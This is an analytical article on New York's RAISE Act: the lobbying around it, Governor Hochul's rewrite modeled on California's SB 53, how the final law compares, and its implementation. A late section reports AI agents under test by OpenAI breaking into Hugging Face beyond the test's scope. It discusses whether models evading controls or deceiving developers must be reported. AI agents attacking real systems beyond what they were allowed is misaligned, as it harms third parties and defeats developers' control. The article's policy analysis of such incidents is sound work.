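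The American Innovators Network's spending is the best documented. State disclosure records that Transformer examined in October show that its contracts with lobbying firms were worth more than $250,000 for the year. One firm offered "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people to "champion responsible AI" through petitions, social media and community outreach. The network had also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising since the start of June. Its Google ads against the RAISE Act cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than 6 million times, and some of its Facebook ads gave readers a form letter to send to the governor. Text messages against the act followed in the weeks before her decision, and Gounardes later mocked their claims to San Francisco Public Press (2026).

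In a 19 December release on the New York State Senate site, the sponsors wrote that tech lobbyists and venture capitalists had "spent millions" trying to kill or weaken the bill. The published figures are lower, with the network's contracts and ads totaling somewhat more than $350,000, part of which paid for opposing other New York bills.

Several larger companies had also increased their spending on AI policy since 2023, according to state ethics and lobbying commission data in Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act. A total that included the larger companies might well reach millions of dollars, but not all of the new lobbying opposed the bill. Anthropic, which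 had taken no official position on it in June, registered to lobby in New York for the first time in July.

The sponsors may also have been counting Leading the Future, a super PAC that eventually spent about $8 million against Bores's campaign for Congress. But its first ad against him appeared only about ten days before Hochul signed, so it is unlikely to have spent much of that by then. The sponsors' claim is plausible, but nobody has published a total that confirms it.

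People on both sides of the debate helped Hochul raise money for her re-election campaign in November 2026. On 3 October, Bores co-hosted a Manhattan restaurant fundraiser that brought in nearly $250,000, with AI experts and software engineers among the guests. Hochul later raised money in San Francisco with help from Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, and Ron Conway, an investor who backed Leading the Future. San Francisco Public Press attributes both accounts to The New York Times. It also reports that Leading the Future itself donated to Hochul, but gives details only about Conway's help.

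David Dayen of The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, wrote that unnamed sources had suggested Hochul delayed acting on the bill to collect as much as possible in campaign donations from both sides. The delay is weak evidence for that, because New York governors often leave disputed bills until December. Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions".

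### California signs first

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. According to Transformer, unnamed insiders thought Hochul was now unlikely to veto the RAISE Act outright, but they worried that she would weaken it. She could copy a law that another Democratic governor had already signed.

Samuels wanted Hochul to copy California's law, and told WRVO (*Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York's AI bill*, 2025) that it was workable and that a New York copy would create "a de facto national standard", because every major tech company is in both states. Bores called the California law a "good first step that states should build upon".

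Copying SB 53 also meant adopting concessions already made in California. After the technology industry objected, California's legislators had cut SB 53's fines, relaxed its reporting rules and dropped outside audits, San Francisco Public Press reported. Supporters of the RAISE Act had expected New York to start from that compromise and add to it.

### The proposal of 9 December

The legislature delivered the bill on Tuesday 9 December, and Hochul returned it the same day with her changes, according to a source familiar with the talks who spoke to Axios. She had crossed out the whole text and replaced it with language almost identical to SB 53, which she must have prepared before the bill formally reached her. She had until 20 December to sign or veto it.

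The first reports relied on anonymous sources. Two people who had read the changes described them to the journalist Issie Lapowsky for *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, and three people familiar with the talks gave WRVO a similar account. But Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) was based on the document setting out the changes, and Gounardes has since confirmed on the record that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach.

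The unnamed sources also made unconfirmed claims. One told Lapowsky that the governor's message was "Take it or leave it". Another said signing this version would differ little from vetoing the bill, because the companies already had to obey the same rules in California. New York would mainly gain the power to punish violations itself. The sources also said the proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked, since the group had indicated it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's. Tech:NYC declined to comment. The people who leaked the marked-up bill seem to have wanted a stronger law, so they had reason to describe the proposal as harshly as they could.

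Axios also reported that the proposal dropped the requirement to report security incidents, but Dayen wrote that it required reports within 15 days, or sooner if someone might die. Dayen's version is more likely to be right, because Hochul had copied SB 53 nearly word for word, and SB 53 requires companies to report critical incidents.

### Trump's order and the stalemate

President Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws on 11 December, two days after Hochul sent her proposal. The order called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue over state laws that conflicted with that policy, and threatened states with the loss of some federal funding.

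Trump's order relied on lawsuits and funding to change state laws and did not cancel any by itself, though WRVO described it as preempting state regulation. An attempt to have Congress block state AI laws through the annual defense bill had just failed. Before Trump signed the order, Hochul had told reporters that it would be "devastating" if the federal government took away states' ability to protect their citizens. She acknowledged that the order was now part of her decision.

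Meanwhile the talks in Albany stalled. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that Hochul treated her proposal as a best offer and the legislators would not accept it. MultiState wrote that she had reportedly threatened a veto if they refused. Parents organized by the Tech Oversight Project were pushing her to keep the June text. One of them, Mary Rodee, whose teenage son died by suicide in 2021 after an online extortion scam, asked about the companies, "Why do they get to fight safety protocols?"

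Hochul had more leverage than the sponsors, because a veto would have made them start again in January. But a veto would also have been awkward for her, because she had said that states must protect people while Washington failed to, and it would have blocked New York's main attempt to do so about a week after Trump's order. The participants have not said publicly whether this influenced her.

### What the legislators won back

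By the end of the following week, both sides had agreed on a text that was still based on California's law. The table shows how the main points changed, according to Lapowsky, Dayen and City & State.

| Point | June bill | Hochul's proposal | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | As Hochul proposed |
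| Distilled models | Covered if distillation cost over $5 million | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Duty to report when a company only has reason to believe an incident has occurred | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safety plans | Detailed testing procedures and "reasonable" protections | General approach to risks | How the company handles risks, "in detail" |
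| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The legislators got their original reporting deadline back. They also obtained a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office can make rules and charge fees to the companies it oversees. It may matter more than the deadline in the long run, because it can ask for further information without a new law.

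Hochul did not give way on which companies the law covered or what they could release. The sponsors also gave up a rule they had cared about, which would have required companies to report a theft of model weights even if nobody had yet been hurt. Gounardes's spokesman, Billy Richling, told San Francisco Public Press that the sponsors had written the June text this way to close a loophole. The agreement instead followed California, where a company has to report a theft only if it leads to death or injury.

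Changing "approach" to "handle" means a company has to say what it does about cyberattacks, rather than write only about its principles. The value of the change will depend on whether the new office and the attorney general insist on the difference.

### Two accounts of the signing

On Friday 19 December, Hochul signed the June text on the understanding that the legislature would replace it early in 2026. In her approval message, which Berman and Oberfield quote, she objected that the text put wide-ranging duties on the largest models "without adequate specificity". She called the planned changes "certain clarifications".

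DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Hochul listed what the agreement would add. Companies would publish safety frameworks with standardized criteria and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and the state would have a new office. If an outsider had modified a model, the developer could say in its report that its knowledge of the incident was limited.

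The June bill already required companies to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 72 hours, though the message lists these as additions. Hochul's own proposal had allowed 15 days for reporting. The message does not mention that she removed the ban on dangerous releases and the provision on distilled models, or that she reduced the fines.

She gave a second reason in her press release, saying the law built on California's and created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". The following Monday she told reporters that "having some consistency with California" made sense and that Trump's order had complicated matters, according to WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence*. She added that the state was not trying to stifle development but had to look at the threats.

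The sponsors presented the result as a victory over the industry. Bores said they had "defeated last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs" to wipe out the bill, as well as Trump's attempt to stop it. Gounardes told City & State that New York now had "the strongest law in the country". Their release described the amended terms as the law Hochul had signed that day, without mentioning that the legislature still had to pass them. It also said the law "increases fines to $3 million" for repeat violations. That was higher than California's maximum but a tenth of the maximum in the bill the legislature had passed in June.

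Others thought Hochul and the companies had won. Berman and Oberfield, lawyers who advise businesses, concluded that the law did not go substantively further than SB 53. On 8 January, Newsom boasted in his State of the State address that New York had "adopted our approach". Gounardes was more candid that month than he had been in December. "We could not get them to see our point of view on that," he said of using California's text. He was still happy with the result and planned to seek more.

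The two sides disagree mostly because one compares the law with Hochul's proposal and the other compares it with the bill that both houses had passed by large majorities. The sponsors won several improvements to the proposal in ten days, but they lost the bill's main restriction on companies and most of its penalties. Bores's claim that they had proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety" is fair, since New York went beyond it on several points. The claim that New York has "the strongest law in the country" is harder to defend, because California's law protects whistleblowers and New York's does not.

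Bores's claim to have defeated Trump was premature. Trump's order relied mainly on lawsuits, and nobody could sue over the final text until the legislature passed it. In *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, written for the law firm Skadden, Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues thought a federal challenge to the law was likely.

### How the companies received it

According to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support and told The New York Times that similar laws in two large state economies were good for AI policy. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, still preferred a national standard but called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction". Anthropic had already endorsed California's SB 53.

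The companies gave up little by offering this support. They would have to comply with SB 53 from 1 January 2026 whatever New York did, and Hochul had removed most of the provisions that would have required something different. Neither company had publicly endorsed the June bill, so their statements are evidence that they liked the alignment with California, but not that they had wanted the RAISE Act.

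Tech:NYC had said in June that the bill would help squander the state's lead in AI, but it now thanked Hochul for positioning New York as "a national model for responsible and balanced AI policy" (Tech:NYC). Leading the Future also accepted the amended law but kept campaigning against Bores (Newsday, 2026).

Some safety advocates were relieved and others were disappointed. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, applauded both states but called their laws "the starting point, not the finish line". Other advocates said the amendments had considerably weakened the act.

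### The campaign against Bores

Bores announced in October 2025 that he was running for the Manhattan congressional seat of Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. Leading the Future, which had started in August with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, named Bores as a target in November. It had described the June bill as a "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic" law that would help China win the AI race.

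The first attack ad ran in the week that Hochul sent her proposal, more than six months before the primary. Lapowsky inferred from the timing that the group may also have been trying to influence the governor. One of her unnamed sources, who was guessing from outside the governor's office, said, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." The ad is unlikely to have shaped a proposal that came out in the same week, although Hochul had known for months that the group had $100 million to spend.

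Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, won the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 with about 39 percent of the vote. Bores came second with 34 percent, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with 10.8 percent, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is "the Fight of Our Time"*.

Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that groups favoring AI safety rules spent $19 million supporting Bores, while Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. The title simplifies who paid. The money against Bores came from venture capitalists and other investors as well as Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, told Newsday that the group had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic contributed $20 million.

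The primary result is weak evidence of how voters saw the RAISE Act, because Lasher, the winner, had co-sponsored it. He had also worked for Nadler and been Hochul's policy director, and both endorsed him. A super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. In his victory speech, he told the two big AI companies that he wouldn't be taking his cues from either of them.

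Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had backed the bill, argued that the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). The attacks may have helped, but the $19 million spent for Bores would also have raised his support, and the vote does not show how much each contributed.

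Adam Kovacevich, founder of the Chamber of Progress, thought such spending was partly a signal to other politicians that they could expect attacks if they pushed AI rules without the industry's input, and help if they had the safety groups' approval. Bores was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed by June 2026, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. Other sponsors of state AI bills might therefore take his defeat as a warning, even if the super PAC did not cause it.

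### Why Hochul wanted California's text

Hochul said her changes would make the bill's terms clearer and keep it consistent with California's law. Her critics said the technology industry had also influenced her. Many people also expected Trump's order to affect her decision.

Hochul's wish for clearer terms explains some of the changes. The June bill did not define how much risk was "unreasonable", and lobbyists had told her that the ban on dangerous releases was vague. But she also replaced or removed the $100 million threshold, the $5 million threshold for distilled models and the $10 million fine, which were all exact figures. Her proposal would also have required less detail in companies' safety plans than the June bill did, and legislators got the word "detail" added.

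Consistency with California explains nearly the whole proposal, including its thresholds and fines. Hochul gave this reason publicly twice, and it fits the document that Bloomberg Government saw. It does not explain why she preferred uniformity to a stronger law, when companies could have complied with both. It also does not rule out industry influence, because the industry was asking for the same thing, and the text would have been much the same whether Samuels's arguments or money from Conway's friends had swayed her.

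Lobbyists asked Hochul to remove the ban, and she did, but the industry did not get everything it asked for. NetChoice and the American Innovators Network wanted her to reject the bill, and strong efforts to extend the reporting deadline to 15 days failed. If her proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked, that group did not dictate it, though other companies may have wanted more.

San Francisco Public Press found that 73 of the 79 letters submitted to legislators supported the bill. Letter counts mostly reflect how well each side organized, but this one makes it harder to argue that Hochul was responding to the weight of public comment. The press accounts do not identify who first suggested copying SB 53, in her office or outside it.

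Fear of a federal lawsuit does not fit the dates well as an explanation for Hochul's proposal to copy SB 53. She sent the proposal two days before Trump signed the order, although he had said that week that he would sign one. After he signed, she agreed to terms stricter than California's, when a governor worried about a lawsuit would probably have done the opposite. Copying SB 53 also offered limited protection, since Levi and colleagues expected the administration to see California's law as part of the same problem. Still, in the order, Trump complained of "50 discordant" state standards, and matching California's rules would have given Hochul a better answer to that complaint than writing her own.

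## The June bill, California's SB 53 and the final law compared

The legislature passed the promised chapter amendment in a little over two months. Bores (A9449) and Gounardes (S8828) introduced matching versions on 6 January 2026, according to Mondaq. The Senate passed the amendment on 28 January, according to FastDemocracy's *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models*. The Assembly passed it on 11 March, the legislature delivered it to Hochul on 20 March, and she signed it on 27 March as chapter 96 of 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*.

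The amendment repeals all of Article 44-B, the part of the General Business Law that the June bill created, and replaces it with a new article of the same number and name, according to the New York State Assembly's *A09449 Summary*. Only the change of starting date took effect immediately. The June text now starts on 1 January 2027, the same day that the repeal and the new text take effect, so it will never be in force apart from eight days in March when it was in force on paper.

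Much of the new text came from California's SB 53. The findings at the start of the bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), list "wildfire forecasting and prevention", a more pressing concern in California than in New York, among the areas where AI has brought advances. The same phrase appears in AGORA's unofficial copy of SB 53, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

New York's drafters left out the mention of testimony from legislative hearings in California's findings, which fits the lack of any sign of a hearing on the RAISE Act. They also left out California's list of the main dangers: hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The sponsors had quoted nearly the same list from the International AI Safety Report throughout 2025, but New York's findings refer only to "catastrophic risks".

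| Item | June bill | SB 53 | Final law | Final law follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on training such models | Anyone training a model with over 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same tests as SB 53, for models with a link to New York | SB 53 |
| Harm threshold | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 | SB 53 |
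| Ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Reasonable protections and detailed testing procedures | Published framework on ten subjects, which the company must follow | Same ten subjects, "in detail" | SB 53, with more detail |
| Public report on each new model | No | Yes | Yes | SB 53 |
| Reportable incidents | Known critical harm, or four kinds of event that show an increased risk of it | Four kinds of event, three of which require actual harm | Same as SB 53 | SB 53 |
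| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule | June bill, plus SB 53's emergency rule |
| Who receives reports | Attorney general and Division of Homeland Security | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Neither |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Neither |
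| Whistleblower protection | No | Yes | No | June bill |
| Enforcing body | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general, plus the new office for registration | Neither, because of the added office |
| Rule-making power | None | Only to accept equivalent federal reporting rules | Broad | Neither |
| Registration and fees | No | No | Yes | Neither |

New York's and California's safety frameworks are nearly identical, but New York's includes the words "in detail", which the legislators won in December. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two frameworks as identical, omitting this difference.

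### A published plan in place of a ban

The final law has no equivalent to the June bill's ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Instead, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, how it responds, whether outsiders test the model, and how it protects unreleased weights. The attorney general can sue a company that does not follow its framework.

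Suppose that Company X promises in its framework not to release a model that can help novices make a pathogen until an outside firm has tested the safeguards. Company Y promises that senior staff will consider the test results and decide whether to release the model. Both then release equally dangerous models without an outside test. Only Company X has broken the law. Because the law penalizes broken promises, a cautious lawyer has a reason to keep the promises modest.

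The other provisions partly counter this. Anyone can read and compare the frameworks, and a company that makes a material change must publish the new version within thirty days and justify it. The attorney general could also cite the words "in detail" to argue that Company Y's one sentence is not a framework.

While Hochul was still deciding on the June bill, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum compared it with SB 53 in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Gluck put the ban under the heading "Strict Liability", which overstates it in the same way as the opponents' comparisons with carmakers. Gluck also found SB 53 more prescriptive about what a safety plan must contain. The final law is therefore a mixed result for people who wanted a strong one. Companies must write about more subjects than the June bill required, but the law sets no minimum for what they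 do about them.

The final law provides for fines but not for the injunctions that the June text also allowed. The attorney general might still be able to seek an injunction under other New York law, since the final law leaves existing remedies in place.

The final law also drops the duty to keep records of each safety test. Instead, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model, which it can do in a system card of the kind the leading companies already publish. It must keep whatever it redacts from published documents for five years, but it is not required to keep the underlying test data. Investigators looking into a disaster might therefore find much less evidence than the June bill would have preserved.

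The final law is looser than the June bill on internal use in one way and stricter in others. "Deploy" no longer includes a company's own use of its model, so a company can run a powerful model internally for months without publishing a report on it. But its framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, the company must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of those risks. SB 53 lets the company choose a different schedule if it is reasonable, while in New York the state has to agree to the change.

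### Revenue in place of training costs

The revenue test changes which companies have the heavier duties. A startup that had spent $300 million training one model with more than 10^26 operations, but had no revenue, would have had every duty under the June bill. Under the final law it is a frontier developer, but not a large one. It must publish a short report on each new model, with basic facts such as the release date and intended uses, and it must report critical safety incidents. It does not need a framework or a registration.

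The startup also faces no fine under the act if it fails to do even that much, because the law reserves civil enforcement for large frontier developers (Davis Polk, 2026). A startup that concealed a fatal accident would be breaking the law but could not be fined under it. This is odd for a law about catastrophes, since a company can build a dangerous model before it earns anything. SB 53 has the same gap.

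The final law is broader than the June bill for a rich company with a cheaper model. At 75 cents per 10^18 operations, a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations costs $82.5 million. The June bill would not have covered the model, because the cost is below $100 million. The final law covers it, and all the duties apply if the company and its affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Falling computer prices would have reduced the June bill's coverage, but they do not affect the final law's threshold, which counts operations.

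The final law also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold. Both further train an existing model, so a company can cross the threshold after the original training run has ended. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold, whereas the June bill applied only once it had trained one. These changes cover some models that the June bill would have missed, but the removal of the distillation clause excludes others.

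Because the law uses the previous year's revenue, a company whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2027 does not take on the heavier duties until January 2028.

The June bill's exemption for academic research covered accredited colleges and universities anywhere, while the final law's covers only those in New York State. The final law also adds an exemption for Empire AI by name, which the R Street Institute's letter had questioned.

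### An office that can write rules

The June bill gave no agency the power to make rules. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services a narrow power to make rules accepting a federal reporting requirement in place of the state's, if the federal one is at least as strict. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether the law's definitions still fit the technology, but it cannot change them.

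New York's new office, in the Department of Financial Services, can make the same kind of federal substitution. It can also adopt any rules it needs to carry out the act, and it can consider requiring companies to submit their frameworks or further reports, such as information about what happened after an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls this "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority". The authority is broader than California's, but any rule must serve the act's purposes of safety and transparency, so the office probably could not use it to restore the ban on dangerous releases.

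The final law keeps one ban, which bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement names the company's owners, and a private company must list everyone who holds at least 5 percent or did in the past five years. After a notice and a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. A full year of fines would come to $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company with this duty.

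In the governor's December 2025 announcement, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Kaitlin Asrow, the acting superintendent of financial services, described her department as a leader in rules for financial companies that adopt AI. Supervising the companies that build the models is a different job, and the value of the rule-making power will depend on whether the office can hire people who understand that job.

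### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer cannot punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and it cannot use a contract to prevent such reports. Large developers must set up an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. In court, once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

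Contractors have no such protection, because California's legislators removed them from the bill before it passed, according to a California legislative committee analysis. New York copied none of these provisions. Workers there have the general protection of section 740 of the Labor Law, which covers more people than SB 53 but does not require an anonymous channel.

In September 2026 Attorney General Letitia James invited people at AI companies to send her confidential complaints about dangerous or illegal conduct. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* predicts that this will lead to more reports from insiders. The invitation gives them a channel for reporting but no additional legal protection.

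### Two cases under the three texts

Each case is assumed to involve a developer that counts as large under all three texts, and a model that passes every test for a frontier model and has a link to New York. The readings in this table are the author's own, and a court or regulator could disagree with any of them.

| Case | June bill | SB 53 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model acting on its own brings down a plane, killing 87 people | Probably reportable to the attorney general and Homeland Security within 72 hours, as evidence of greater risk | Reportable to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | Reportable to the new office within 72 hours |
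| A model gives expert help with a biological weapon that kills 87 | Probably reportable, on the same ground | Reportable, unless similar information was public elsewhere | Same as SB 53, within 72 hours |
| A model gives a mechanic wrong advice, and the plane crashes, killing 87 | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face during a test | Probably reportable within 72 hours | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable |

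#### A plane with 87 passengers

The 87 deaths in Blumencranz's question on the Assembly floor would pass the lower threshold in SB 53 and the final law. The number matters less, though, because both laws also require a report when a developer loses control of a frontier model and even one person dies or is injured.

The harm threshold matters if nobody lost control in that sense, because the company would then have to ask whether a catastrophic risk had come true. That requires a single incident that caused enough harm and in which the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight.

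The final law's list of crimes is shorter than the June bill's, which included reckless crimes in general. If a model recklessly caused a plane crash, the developer could argue that a human who did the same would have committed manslaughter, which is not on the list. But the final law names cyberattacks, which the June bill did not mention. If the model crashed the plane by attacking an air traffic system, the cyberattack would count as a listed crime.

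The mechanic's case is probably the most likely way for an AI model to contribute to a crash in the near future. None of the texts covers it, because a human made the decision and the model neither escaped control nor committed a crime. The victims' families would have to rely on ordinary law.

In qualifying cases, SB 53 and the final law also require a developer that discovers an imminent risk of further deaths to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The June bill had no such rule. None of the texts sets a fine for the deaths themselves. Under the final law, the attorney general could sue if the company reported late, misled the public or did not follow its own framework. Under the June bill, she could also have argued that the company should never have released the model.

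#### The breach of Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers, according to the technical report it published in August. METR, which investigated independently, reported that about 700 agents took part. The breach is not known to have killed or injured anyone, or to have caused anything close to $1 billion in damage.

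The June text would probably have required a report, because its list of incidents included unrequested autonomous behavior and critical failures of controls. OpenAI had asked for hacking in a test, but not for an attack on a real company. The event also had to be "demonstrable evidence" of a greater risk of critical harm. An unplanned attack by hundreds of agents is about as strong as such evidence gets before a disaster, though OpenAI could have argued that a breach without casualties was a long way from a billion-dollar crime. If the 72 hours began with OpenAI's finding on 20 July, they would have ended on 23 July, but they might have begun earlier if OpenAI already had facts that supported a reasonable belief.

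The ban in the June bill would not have applied to the test, because evaluating a model did not count as deploying it. The ban could have mattered later if OpenAI had wanted to release the same model.

SB 53 was the only one of the three texts in force that July. Three of its four kinds of incident clearly don't fit the OpenAI case, because they require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes behavior during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception, so the exclusion might not have applied. But escaping the limits of a test is not necessarily deception, and someone would have to show that the agents had misled OpenAI. On the better reading, OpenAI did not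 have to report. If it did, the 15-day deadline, counted from 20 July, was 4 August.

The public may never learn whether OpenAI filed a report. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the yearly summaries California must publish from January 2027 will be anonymous. New York's law keeps reports secret in the same way, and the state will publish its first summary in 2028.

The final law has the same four kinds of incident, so a similar breach in 2027 would probably not be reportable in New York either, and the faster deadline would not apply. While SB 53 was pending, California's legislators narrowed several kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the same committee analysis, and New York adopted the narrower text. The industry had complained that the June definition would produce needless reports. Perhaps it would have, but it would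 also have covered this breach, which is the kind of warning the sponsors wanted the state to receive.

Under the final law, a company in OpenAI's position would still have to follow whatever its framework promised about containing models, and it could not mislead the public about having done so. The victim could report the suspected incident to the office, as any member of the public can. The office could also try to use its rule-making power to require reports of near misses, although a company might answer that the legislature had already decided which incidents count. Outside the frontier laws, Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that a few states have sued or are considering suing over AI agents' intrusions into other people's websites. They have generally relied on consumer protection law.

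### Preparing for 1 January 2027

The new office is called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. On 21 September 2026 Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. He had been general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, which sells security and compliance tools. The state budget includes $10.4 million for staff and computer systems, according to *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ* on the Ukrainian news site Finance.ua. That is a reasonable start for supervising a handful of companies, though each of them could spend more than that on lawyers.

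The registration portal opened on 10 November, and large frontier developers must use it by 1 January, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). According to the office's page, telling the police about an emergency within 24 hours does not replace the 72-hour report to the state. A spokesperson would not say how the state would act against companies that do not register. The state can impose the daily fine, and it will publish a list of the companies that have filed, which would make missing names easy to notice.

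Hochul also opened a research center at Binghamton University, a state university, with $55 million in donations and capital. The center will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The center is the closest New York has come to the outside audit that the sponsors removed in June 2025. But the act gives it no right to enter a company, test an unreleased model or read a redacted passage, so it will need companies' cooperation to see anything they have not published. Labenz had raised the same worry about private auditors.

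On 17 November James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, which will enforce the RAISE Act and other AI laws. It will be part of her office's Economic Justice Division and provide technical help to other investigators, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). She was still hiring lawyers for it later that month. The unit matters because DIGIT cannot sue a company that ignores its own framework. DIGIT receives the reports and decides whether to pass them on, and the attorney general decides whether to go to court.

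Hochul has said she wants to build on the law. In September she was studying "kill switches", emergency mechanisms that could isolate or shut down an advanced model acting out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). Such a requirement, which SB 1047 had included, would go further than the text Hochul insisted on nine months earlier, because it would impose a specific safeguard instead of asking companies to describe their own.

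A federal challenge remains possible. President Trump's December 2025 order calls for lawsuits on grounds that include interstate commerce and free speech, according to Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety*. In late November 2026 law firms were still telling clients that the act would take effect on 1 January, so no court had blocked it by then. Congress could also replace the act, and Crowell & Moring wrote that new congressional majorities had promised federal AI legislation. SB 53 explicitly gives way where federal law preempts it. New York's act has no such clause, but a valid federal law would still prevail over it.

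Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its requirements are similar to California's, but it adds independent audits of whether companies comply. Crowell & Moring describes the three states' laws together as a de facto national standard, while The Paypers emphasizes that they are not uniform. Both are right, since the main duties are alike and a company can handle the differences by following the strictest rule each time, which now means New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and Illinois's audit. Bores called New York's law "the strongest AI transparency law in the country" when Hochul signed it, but Illinois's law will be stronger on outside checking by the time New York's takes effect.
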